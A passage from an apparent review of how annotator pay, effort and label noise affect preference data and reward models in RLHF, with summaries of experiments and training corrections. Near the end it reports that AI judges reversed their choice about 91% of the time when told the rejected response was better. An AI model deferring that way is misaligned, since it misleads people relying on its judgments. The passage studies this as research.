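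Zhang and colleagues therefore look for schemes in which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score, assuming the other person is honest. Honesty is then the best choice under any payment rule that rises with the score. A simple way to do this is to turn the score into a lottery, so that a score 70% of the way up the scale has a 70% chance of winning a fixed prize. Only the average score then matters. But reducing the score to a single win or loss discards most of what the client learned from the answers. With 100 questions and a plain agreement score, the lottery result is only a tenth as sensitive to effort, relative to luck, as the original score. Splitting the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each recovers some of that sensitivity.

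Zhang and colleagues' own scheme, called enforced agreement, avoids the lottery. The client decides in advance how many times each answer should appear, such as 50 times each in 100 questions. If Alice picks response 1 on 60 of them, the client switches 10 of those answers, chosen at random, to response 2, then counts how often she agrees with Bob. She can't gain by giving the more popular answer too often, because the client changes the surplus. They prove that answering honestly gives an annotator the best chance of reaching any given score, as long as there are only two possible answers and honest people's answers are positively related.

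A simulation with 50 annotators and 500 tasks calculated how much a client would have to spend to get a given level of effort. It based the annotators' answers on real labels about which chemical compounds were suitable to synthesize. Enforced agreement with a bonus for high scores was the cheapest combination, and cost less than any scheme with linear pay. Its advantage grew as the client asked for more effort.

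This result differs from the theorems that favor linear pay because the two analyses make different assumptions about annotators. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators dislike risk, so the company must pay them extra to accept a bonus they might miss. In the simulation, annotators care only about average pay, and the client can't pay them less than zero. Linear pay then wastes money on low scores that annotators could get with little effort, while a cutoff reserves the money for scores that are hard to reach without trying. Which rule is cheaper for real annotators depends on how much they dislike uncertain pay, which neither analysis measures.

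Enforced agreement would also add little to ordinary preference comparisons. If the client orders the two responses at random, response 1 is better about half the time, so neither answer is more popular. In that case, simply paying for agreement already makes honesty the best choice in Zhang and colleagues' model. Zhang and colleagues also assume that Bob is honest, so their scheme doesn't answer Gao and colleagues' objection. If Alice and Bob both always pick the longer response, each chooses response 1 about half the time. The client changes about four of Alice's 100 answers, and she still agrees with Bob on about 96. Two people who agree as often as OpenAI's summary annotators did would agree on about 72.

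## Whether paying for accuracy improves labels

These payment rules all assume that annotators will produce better labels if they have more reason to be careful. If a bonus for accuracy does improve labels, annotators' lack of effort is probably a large part of why labels are poor, because a bonus should help much less with differing tastes or a lack of knowledge.

Researchers have tested accuracy bonuses on several kinds of paid work, but there seems to be no controlled test on preference comparisons. The golden-question experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest, but it had no control group because all of its annotators could earn the bonus.

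### A bonus for checking facts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant recent test, run at Google DeepMind. People on Prolific read responses from Google's Gemini, researched one sentence from each response online, and judged whether it was accurate. The answer key was the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking. Across all 1,918 sentences, participants matched the key 75.1% of the time and an AI fact-checker 87.7%.

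The bonus experiment focused on 280 harder sentences, on which the AI had low confidence. Everyone earned an hourly wage, and one group could also earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. Accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, which isn't a significant difference. But the groups in this round averaged only 72 people, and the margin of error ranges from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about eight.

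The 80% target may have weakened the incentive. Participants rated about 14 sentences an hour. Over 14 sentences, someone who is right 70% of the time has a 16% chance of reaching the target, and someone who is right 75% of the time has a 28% chance. Improving from 70% to 75% would therefore add only about 12% of an hour's pay on average, and many participants may have decided that they couldn't earn the bonus.

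Participants worked more slowly when they could earn a payment for accuracy, which suggests they tried harder, but they didn't get many more sentences right.

The bonus may have helped on the sentences that the AI got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Jain and colleagues suggest that these sentences were also harder for people. The evidence is weak because the result only just reached significance (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons. With four independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 18% of the time. The overall figures also imply that accuracy on the other hard sentences fell from 71.3% to about 70%. If the bonus made participants quicker to call a sentence inaccurate, their accuracy could have risen on one set and fallen on the other without any improvement in their judgment.

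Two other groups had help from the AI. One saw its search results and the evidence it had selected, and was right 73.3% of the time without a bonus and 72.4% with one. The other also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, and was also slightly less accurate with the bonus. People in this second group who could earn the bonus still often followed the AI when its verdict was wrong. They were right in only about 40% of those cases, an estimate based on the effect size that Jain and colleagues report.

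The bonus alone raised accuracy by less than two points, though there was room for more improvement. Seeing the evidence raised it by six points, and in a later round, when many participants had practiced on similar tasks, unassisted accuracy on the hard sentences was 74.1%. Better raters may have been more likely to return, so practice may not explain the whole gain. Still, these results suggest that difficulty finding and interpreting evidence limited participants more than lack of effort did. Wen and colleagues' evaluators likewise accepted many wrong answers, even though they earned more for correct verdicts.

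### Small gains on math questions and photographs

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied how well people answer multiple-choice questions alone and with a chatbot. In the first of two pilots, 100 people earned a flat $5. In the second, 60 people earned $5 plus a bonus of $0.10 for each correct answer, up to $1.30. On the math questions that both pilots used, accuracy was about three points higher in the second pilot, and conversations with the chatbot were slightly longer.

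The second pilot did better in 19 of 27 comparisons, which covered different levels of difficulty, different chatbots and people working alone. If the bonus made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this favorable would occur about 3% of the time. But the comparisons weren't independent, because the same people contributed to several of them. Chang and colleagues also ran the pilots one after the other instead of randomly assigning people to them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

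The bonus was probably too small to justify much effort by itself. Over 13 questions, a participant whose accuracy rises by three percentage points earns an average of four cents more. If the bonus did help, it may have worked mainly by making people expect somebody to check their answers.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, had 307 people on Prolific judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were wheelchair accessible. Everyone earned £4.50, and a randomly assigned half could earn another £3 if at least eight out of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Those offered the bonus took 27% longer per photograph, and their accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 78.2% for the others.

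This improvement is expensive. Someone with 80% accuracy has about a 68% chance of winning the bonus, so the bonus costs around £2 per person. It produces about two more correct labels per person, at roughly £1 each, compared with about 6p for a correct label at the base rate.

Clearer instructions had a much larger effect than the bonus. One group was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help, and it labeled 74.9% of the photographs correctly. A second group received incomplete rules and reached 76.8%. A third received the full rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail, and reached 85.6%. The bonus made a significant difference only in the third group.

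However, the researchers had used those same rules to write the answer key. Someone who sensibly judged that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail would be marked wrong, however long they looked at the photograph. Part of the gain therefore came from telling people which definition the researchers had in mind. Detailed guidelines can also tell annotators how the client defines a better response in preference comparisons, but if the client wants to know what people like, the guidelines can replace the annotators' preferences with the client's.

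### Older experiments on crowd work

Mason and Watts (2009) found that paying crowd workers more led them to complete more tasks but not to do each one better. Several later studies agreed. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found a task on which pay did improve quality, and tried to explain why their result differed.

In one experiment, 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes for a base payment of $0.50. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who were told they would get the extra $1 regardless of how well they did also found 1.3 more, but the conditional bonus was cheaper because only workers who reached the target received it.

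Ho and colleagues suggest that unconditional pay improved the work because pay on Mechanical Turk was never fully unconditional. A client could reject poor work, and the worker would then lose the payment and get a lower approval rating. A higher payment therefore gave workers more to lose. To test this, the researchers promised some workers the base payment for finding just one mistake. Among workers offered no bonus, those with this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

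Ho and colleagues also compared four tasks and found that bonuses helped on those where workers who spent longer did better work. They suggest that clients check for this pattern before paying for accuracy. The check can mislead, because skilled or conscientious people may take longer and do better, in which case slowing everyone else down wouldn't make them equally accurate. The fact-checkers at Google DeepMind slowed down for a bonus but improved little.

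### Why the results differ

The main results are easier to compare side by side, although the tasks and measures are different.

| Task | Maximum bonus as a share of base pay | Change in accuracy with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding planted spelling mistakes | 200% | 1.3 more of 20 mistakes found (6.5 points) |
| Checking facts in hard sentences | 100% of the hourly rate | 1.6 points, not significant |
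| Labeling photographs of entrances | 67% | 1.9 points |
| Answering math questions | 26% | about 3 points, without random assignment |

The largest gain came in finding spelling mistakes, where effort helps most directly. Nearly anyone can find more mistakes by rereading the article, but rereading a sentence about phosphorus doesn't tell you whether it is true, and a web search helps only if you can find and understand a good source. Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 papers, as summarized by Ho and colleagues, also found that rewards improve performance where more effort produces better results, as in memory and clerical tasks.

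A bonus also improves accuracy less when people are already trying. Jain and colleagues paid by the hour, asked participants to put quality before quantity, and explained why fact-checking matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory recommends a similar arrangement when the client can't measure quality. The participants labeling photographs, by contrast, earned a fixed fee for the batch, so they gained by finishing early. Those without a bonus spent only about two and a half seconds on each picture. Even there, the bonus removed only about a tenth of the errors.

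The size of the bonus matters, but the effect doesn't grow steadily with it. Ho and colleagues found that a bonus had an effect only if it was large enough for workers to notice. In an earlier study of 14 payment schemes, bonuses of $0.03 on a base of $0.30 made little difference. Gneezy and Rustichini found that students answering IQ questions did worse with a very small bonus than with none. Yin and colleagues offered between 4 and 32 times the base payment and saw no difference between the amounts, perhaps because even the smallest was enough to get workers' full effort. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of human-AI decisions, also warns that a large bonus may not improve the work and recommends testing the amount in a pilot.

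All four tasks in the table had an answer key or something close to one, which preference comparisons usually lack. Fact-checking and image labeling are not preference comparisons, but fact-checking is part of many of them, because an annotator who misses a false claim may choose the wrong response. The experiment by Jain and colleagues therefore suggests that bonuses may do little about mistakes that take skill to find. It can't show whether people who prefer short answers would still disagree with people who prefer long ones if both had more reason to read carefully.

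None of these experiments removed a time limit or a reward for volume either, though many commercial annotators work under such conditions. Removing that pressure to hurry would test the effort-saving explanation better than adding a small bonus for accuracy. The small gains show that extra money often does little for people recruited for a short study. Annotators who lose pay when a timer runs out might improve much more if the time pressure were removed.

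### Whether payment crowds out motivation

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that payment can also make the work worse. They think annotation platforms rely too heavily on pay and on splitting work into small, repetitive tasks. In their account, people who might have found the work interesting come to see it only as a way to earn money. These annotators then look for shortcuts, such as asking a chatbot, and clients respond with more rewards and tighter controls, which reduce the annotators' interest further. Santy and colleagues recommend games and other settings in which people produce useful data because they enjoy the activity.

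The argument relies on psychology experiments and comparisons between platforms rather than new data about annotators. In a 1973 experiment, Lepper and colleagues promised a reward for drawing to some preschool children who liked to draw. After the rewards stopped, these children spent less time drawing than those who had received no reward or an unexpected one. Judges also rated the drawings made for a promised reward as slightly worse.

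Annotators differ from these children in two important ways. The children already enjoyed drawing, but few people enjoy comparing answers about tax law. Laux and colleagues report that research reviews consistently find that money improves performance on uninteresting work, but reach conflicting conclusions about interesting work. The children's loss of interest also appeared mainly after the rewards stopped, whereas annotators usually stop working when their pay ends.

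Santy and colleagues also point out that volunteers produce good material on Wikipedia and Reddit. But those volunteers choose subjects they care about, and other users correct or vote down poor contributions. Removing annotators' pay wouldn't recreate those conditions.

The experiments on accuracy bonuses give little support to the idea that payment lowers quality. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose, except with very small bonuses and among fact-checkers with AI help, whose slight declines were not significant. But most of these experiments involved a few minutes or hours of work, and Santy and colleagues describe a decline that develops over time. Nobody seems to have followed annotators long enough to test for it.

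### An experiment on preference comparisons

A better test would randomly assign annotators to different pay terms and have them all label the same preference comparisons. Half would earn a fixed amount per comparison, and half an hourly wage with no time limit. Within each half, one group would get no bonus, one would get a bonus for accuracy, and one would get a bonus of the same average size regardless of accuracy. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of rewarding accuracy from that of paying more, as the proofreading experiment did.

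The comparisons would need to include pairs in which experts have verified a mistake that should settle the choice, such as an invented source. The worse response should be the longer one in half of these pairs, so that annotators couldn't do well by judging length. The bonus would depend on these pairs, which annotators shouldn't be able to recognize. Other pairs would differ only in matters of taste, and each annotator would see some of them again a week or two later. The three explanations predict different effects of the bonus:

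| Main cause of disagreement | Accuracy on pairs with a verified mistake | Agreement with one's own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort by guessing | rises | rises |
| Different tastes | already high, little change | already high, little change |
| No settled or competent judgment | low, little change | low, little change |

Annotators who use a shortcut already repeat their choices, so only their accuracy column would change. If all three causes contribute, the size of the changes would show how much of the problem better pay can fix.

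To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 78%, the researchers would need about 3,100 labels on the verified pairs from each group. They might need twice as many, because labels from the same annotator tend to be right or wrong together. At that higher number, plus an equal number of labels on taste pairs, the six groups would produce about 75,000 labels. At four minutes per label and $20 an hour, these would cost about $100,000 before bonuses and expert checks, a fifth of the price of a small commercial data contract.

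The researchers could then train a reward model on each group's labels and compare the results. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used this method to compare working conditions, but not pay. Its reward model improved by 1.1 points when annotators received information such as guidelines and how controversial the task was, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other language models. The researchers could add a group with those tools and no bonus to test whether a client gets more from helping annotators find mistakes than from paying them to look harder.

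Researchers should also run the experiment for several weeks and then withdraw the bonus. If payment crowds out intrinsic motivation, annotators who lose the bonus should become less accurate than those who never had one.

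## What careless labels do to the trained model

Better working conditions and checks cost money, and a developer could skip them if training works well despite careless labels. Researchers disagree about whether it does. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) suggests that the noise averages out with enough comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that some errors lean in one direction and that the reward model is likely to learn them. Both can be right because they describe different kinds of error.

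### Errors that cancel out

In the earlier example, coin flips at a commitment level of 0.6 turned an 80–20 preference into 68–32. This cut the preferred response's lead over an even split from 30 points to 18, but the preferred response would stay ahead at any commitment level above zero.

The random error in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so if careless labeling reduces a lead to η times its original size, a developer needs roughly 1/η² times as many labels to detect it. The table shows how quickly the number of labels grows as η falls. Guessing on 40% of comparisons reverses only 20% of the labels, because half of all guesses match the careful answer by luck.

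| Comparisons guessed | Labels reversed | Labels needed, compared with careful work | Careful labels that 100,000 of these are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1.6 times | 64,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 60% | 30% | 6.3 times | 16,000 |
| 80% | 40% | 25 times | 4,000 |
| 90% | 45% | 100 times | 1,000 |

A reward model fits one set of weights to the whole dataset, so correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a wrong one. The developer therefore doesn't have to buy many labels for the same pair.

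Buying more labels to make up for careless ones is still expensive. In the earlier pay example, an annotator who reads 60% of comparisons averages 2.8 minutes per comparison. With 2.8 times as many labels, the developer pays for nearly eight minutes of work to get the information a careful annotator would have provided in four.

Labels chosen by coin flip also shrink the gaps between scores, especially the large ones. When careful readers split 60 to 40, the true gap is 0.41, but at a commitment level of 0.6 the fitted gap is 0.24. When they split 99 to 1, the gap falls from 4.6 to 1.35. A glaring mistake should lower a response's score about 11 times as much as a slight weakness, but with these labels it lowers the score less than six times as much. More labels won't correct this, but a developer who knows the commitment level can.

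### Errors that add up

In the earlier example of a length shortcut, the shorter response got only 48% of the votes, though 80% of careful readers preferred it. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about ten points, so the developer can't tell which response most annotators favor. Collecting 10,000 labels reduces the margin to one point, and the developer can then wrongly conclude with confidence that the longer response is better.

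The shorter response loses its majority whenever η × p is below one half, where p is the share of careful readers who prefer it. For a pair that careful readers split 80 to 20, this happens when annotators skip more than 37.5% of the reading. For a 60–40 pair, skipping 17% is enough. When 80% of careful readers prefer the longer response, the shortcut raises its share to 88%, so a developer who checks only those pairs will see nothing wrong.

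Even a slight lean can matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of annotators whose shared conditions shift a preference from 50% to 53%, which adds only 0.12 to the score gap. How much this changes the trained model depends on how strongly the developer penalizes it for drifting from the starting model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the standard formula for the best response to a reward:

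new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the score and β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, and long answers score 0.12 higher than they should, training raises their share to 77% when β is 0.1 and to 92% when β is 0.05.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that RLHF dramatically amplified a slight skew toward length in the preference data. In another study it cites, an AI annotator that followed a principle of preferring longer responses reproduced about 57% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, which suggests that the skew in human labels is slight. That figure doesn't show how many of those labels came from people who hadn't read the responses.

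### Experiments with deliberate errors

Researchers can test the averaging argument by corrupting a known share of labels and training on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this at Google in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using a small model that summarized Reddit posts and answered requests for help. They took correct labels from a larger reward model, made 5% to 50% of them wrong, and trained the small model on them with DPO. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

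When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did slight harm at 50%, when the labels contained no information. The table above shows roughly the same pattern, with the value of the data falling by a little over half as the share of reversed labels rises from 20% to 30%, and to nothing as it rises from 40% to 50%.

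Gao and colleagues conclude that the amount of label noise matters but its type doesn't. But they tested only randomly flipped labels, labels drawn from a flattened probability curve, and random errors in each response's score. None of these favors one kind of response, so the conclusion doesn't extend to shortcuts that do.

Most newer experiments also use random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, and performance followed the same trend as with perfect labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The underlying theory predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones and tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced,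 75.7% with half, and 72.2% with three-quarters.

The average doesn't show how unevenly the loss fell across questions. With three-quarters of the labels replaced, the reward model still picked the right answer on 87% of ordinary chat questions but only 55% of hard ones, barely better than chance. The paper also reports that its models withstood a "systematic shift" in the labels, but the shift was symmetric, so it didn't favor either kind of response.

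Wu swapped winners and losers at random in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on held-out labels fell by 0.9 points, and at 30% it was still above 61%. The average gap between the scores of winning and losing responses shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when 16% of labels were swapped, and for the larger, when 33% were.

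Wu treats the halving as a loss of signal that ordinary accuracy checks miss, but much of it is arithmetic. On close pairs, swapping a quarter of the labels should halve the gap even if the model still ranks every response correctly. The smaller model's changed picks are a better sign of damage. It changed its pick on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were swapped and on 20% when 30% were swapped, although retraining might have changed some of these anyway. The "clean" labels weren't very clean either, since the annotators in Wu's human experiment agreed with Anthropic's labels only 56.1% of the time.

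Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices using the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the choices improved on a random pick. When half the labels were swapped, the reward model's choices were no better than random picks, yet its own scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Adding responses can't lower the highest score, so a developer who watches only those scores will see apparent progress however bad the labels are.

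Random labeling errors may make a reward model favor longer responses. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Perhaps length is so easy to learn that the model relies on it more when the labels contain less information about other qualities. Wu's figure of 0.39, with 50% swapped, is a rank correlation, so it isn't comparable to these. The ordinary correlation at 50% was 0.15.

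In another test, Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Annotators have the most trouble with close pairs, but the first result doesn't show what happens when they guess, because guesses are right half the time and Wu made every one of those labels wrong. That is closer to annotators all using the same shortcut.

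Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested directional errors. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data after flipping some labels, either at random or to favor shorter responses. Once length-based flips reached 20%, Dr. DPO, an existing method designed to withstand noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. One likely reason is that such methods discount labels that don't fit the general pattern, and when the errors form a pattern of their own, some of the discounted labels are correct.

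None of these tests can show whether a developer would notice a shortcut in real data. Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels from the same annotators. If those annotators favor longer responses, a reward model that does the same will score well.

### Filtering out doubtful pairs

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 methods of cleaning preference data. Each method identifies unreliable labels using an AI judge, a reward model or a simple rule, then removes or reverses them.

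Gao and colleagues tried removing pairs whose two responses had similar scores. Keeping only pairs with a predicted winner at 80% confidence or more discarded over half the data but improved the trained model under two of their three types of noise. One of these was the flattened curve, where errors cluster on close pairs. Filtering didn't help against random flips, because they mislabel obvious pairs as often as close ones. So this kind of filter works better on labels from annotators who read hastily than on labels from those who don't read at all.

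The result is also optimistic, because the researchers measured confidence with the same reward model that defined the right answers, while a developer would have to use one trained on the doubtful labels. Discarding close pairs removes many honest disagreements and the subtle distinctions that a developer may be paying for.

### Changing the training formula

A developer can instead keep every label and trust each one less. Label smoothing does this by mixing in a little of the loss for the opposite label. If ε is the share of labels that have been reversed, the smoothed loss is

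(1 − ε) × loss as labeled + ε × loss if reversed

This stops the model from becoming too sure of any one label, but it doesn't undo the errors. Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the second term instead, and rescale:

[(1 − ε) × loss as labeled − ε × loss if reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example of the two beach summaries, the loss was 0.31 if the annotator picked the higher-scoring summary and 1.31 if they picked the other. Suppose the higher-scoring summary is the right choice and 20% of labels are reversed. The corrected loss is then −0.02 for a right label and 1.65 for a wrong one. Its average over four right labels and one wrong one is 0.31, the same as the original loss when every label is right. Label smoothing would give an average of 0.63.

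The correction removes the bias but can't replace the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as clean data would. If annotators guess on a share 1 − η of comparisons, half of those labels are reversed on average, so ε = (1 − η)/2 and 1 − 2ε = η. This gives the same factor of 1/η² as before.

They tested the correction on a simple task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, with 10,000 training pairs and 40% of the labels flipped at random. A separate model scored the reviews for positive sentiment.

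| Training method | Ordinary loss, clean labels | Ordinary loss, 40% flipped | Label smoothing, 40% flipped | Corrected loss, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Those 10,000 labels were equivalent to only about 400 clean ones by the formula. That was apparently enough to learn what a positive review looks like, but it may not be enough for harder tasks. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that, on safety comparisons, both label smoothing and the correction made performance fall more slowly as random flips increased, but it still dropped noticeably as the flip rate approached 30%.

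Correcting for random guessing can increase the error if annotators instead used a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response. If the shorter response is better but gets 48% of the votes, a developer who assumes that annotators guessed on 40% of comparisons will calculate its true support as 46.7%. The formula moves every result further from an even split, even when most annotators chose the worse response.

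Newer methods try to discount individual labels. Cho and colleagues propose one that adjusts the model slightly in the direction that most reduces the average score gap, then gives less weight to the pairs whose own gap shrinks most. It performed better than the alternatives under both random and length-based flips. But when they flipped 20% of labels at random, only 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were wrong.

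The method also didn't make up for bad labels. Flipping 20% of labels at random lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on a standard benchmark from 35.7% to 27.8%, below the 32.1% that a simpler method had reached with the original labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is right, reversed or really a tie, and it outperformed competing methods when 5% to 30% of labels were flipped, again at random.

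*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a wrong label depend on the content of the pair. This could in principle capture a shortcut, but no one can tell from the labels alone whether annotators liked long responses or chose them without reading. A developer who suspects a length shortcut could correct for length, but this can also remove real preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Bu and colleagues of two such corrections. Both weakened the link between score and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where length matters and annotators prefer the longer response.

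Trusted labels would help to separate the two. In simulations, the method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which researchers tuned on labels they knew to be correct, had lower errors than its rivals when label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, at least when that feature had a skewed distribution. Even then, no method they tried could correct for wrong labels on close calls.

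### Giving careful annotators more weight

A developer who knows which annotator made each label can discount labels by annotator rather than one by one. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) assume that an annotator's label comes from the model's prediction with probability β, and from a random guess otherwise. With two options, this is the coin-flip formula with β in place of η. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. Training estimates each annotator's β along with the model's other parameters, without an answer key. The method also works with only one label per item, when a majority vote is impossible.

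On three sets of real crowd labels, including one that marked whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. With simulated annotators answering multiple-choice questions, it beat ordinary training by 5.0 points. The real-data test favored the method because the researchers kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct answers, and annotators in most workforces probably differ less in accuracy.

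These tasks had right answers, but in preference data, an annotator with unusual tastes would look unreliable, and training would discount their opinion. The method also still worked when annotators made systematic errors, but each annotator's errors followed a separate rule. If most annotators take the same shortcut, the model will learn it, and careful annotators will seem to be guessing.

### Having AI label the pairs again

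Developers can also replace doubtful labels with labels from a language model. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, released in July 2025, did this, starting from 40 million public preference pairs and keeping 26 million.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs with search engines and other tools. Language models labeled many more, guided by similar examples that people had already checked. The developers then trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each pair it got wrong, they found up to eight similar pairs to label next, and fewer for pairs it got right with low confidence. They repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human help. They kept pairs whose labels matched their own high-confidence predictions and marked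 others for another look.

One of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison averaged 73.8% with 70 billion parameters. The new model also started from a newer language model, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement, but in the developers' ablations, careful curation mattered as well as scale. Changing the training formula, or loss, helped less. Among the earlier models in the comparison built on Gemma-2-27B, every version with a modified loss had a lower average than the original.

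Much smaller models can also relabel data. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a model of under half a billion parameters on 30% of the human labels, had it label the rest, and trained a larger model on the result. They weighted each pair by

2 × [1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) − 1/2]

where Δ is the small model's score gap. A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. The larger model did better with these weighted labels than with human labels on the same pairs, and on Anthropic's data it still did better when the small model had seen only 20% of the human labels. The evidence comes from single training runs, and another reward model judged the answers.

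The averaging argument offers an explanation for how a small model could improve on the annotators whose labels it was trained on. The model can't memorize each annotator's lapses, so it learns what their labels have in common, and its own labels leave out much of the random error. By the same reasoning, it would learn a shortcut the annotators share and apply it more consistently than they did. If it is most confident about pairs where one response is much longer, the weighting will also emphasize those pairs.

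Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared AI labels with those of trained people and crowd workers. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 language models used the same written instructions to label texts from 14 political science studies, for example by deciding whether a passage was about taxes. The researchers didn't discuss the texts with each other. Another 165 crowd workers labeled smaller samples.

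On the seven tasks where the students agreed most with each other, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.61, and every AI model but the oldest agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' agreement with each other fell to 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the students considerably less than the AI models did. The AI models also disagreed with each other most on texts that divided the students.

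Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer attentive human coders on quality alone. That may be fair for tasks like deciding whether a passage is about taxes, although one of the 13 models had helped to write the instructions. But saying which answer one likes is a different task. We also can't tell from the crowd workers' low agreement whether they were careless, because they had less relevant training than the students.

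### Checking AI labels against people

The main objection to AI labels is that the models may share biases, so adding more models or labels won't reveal the error. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students and six language models compared 300 pairs of responses in Chinese. The students agreed with each other 77% to 80% of the time, the models with each other 90% to 96%, and the models with the students 74% to 90%.

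High agreement between AI models could mean that they make fewer random errors than people, or that they make the same errors. If all errors were random and independent, the agreement within each group would imply that students and AI models agree about 85% of the time. They agreed 83% of the time on average. The two-point shortfall might reflect biases that the AI models share, but with only 300 pairs it could easily be due to chance. This calculation also can't detect any bias that the students had too.

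AI labels can also be wrong because of simple bugs, such as the scoring bug Wu describes in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of AI ratings. The bug was found through manual inspection months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. AI judges can also be too deferential. When Wu told AI models that the response they had rejected was much better and suggested reconsidering, the typical model switched its choice about 91% of the time. An AI model reviewing an annotator's label might therefore do better if it compares the responses before seeing the label.

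Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people review the cases on which AI models disagree. This directs human effort to ambiguous items but misses errors that all the models share, which a random sample would include. A random sample also lets a developer correct the AI labels statistically. Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 pairs and picks the longer response in 65% of them. In a random sample of 1,000 of those pairs, the judge picks the longer response 64% of the time, while careful people pick it 57% of the time. The developer can subtract this seven-point difference from 65% and estimate that people would pick the longer response in 58% of all the pairs, give or take about three points.

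The same adjustment can apply to the training loss. *ABC-Align* (2026) develops a prediction-powered method, meaning one that combines many AI predictions with a few trusted labels in this way. Its synthetic experiment uses an AI teacher whose scoring rule differs from the true one, and the more it differs, the more of the teacher's labels are wrong. Collecting more labels from that teacher would only give a more precise estimate of its incorrect rule.

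The correction is only as good as the trusted labels. If the people who make them also rush and judge responses by length, the developer will adjust the AI labels to match that shortcut.
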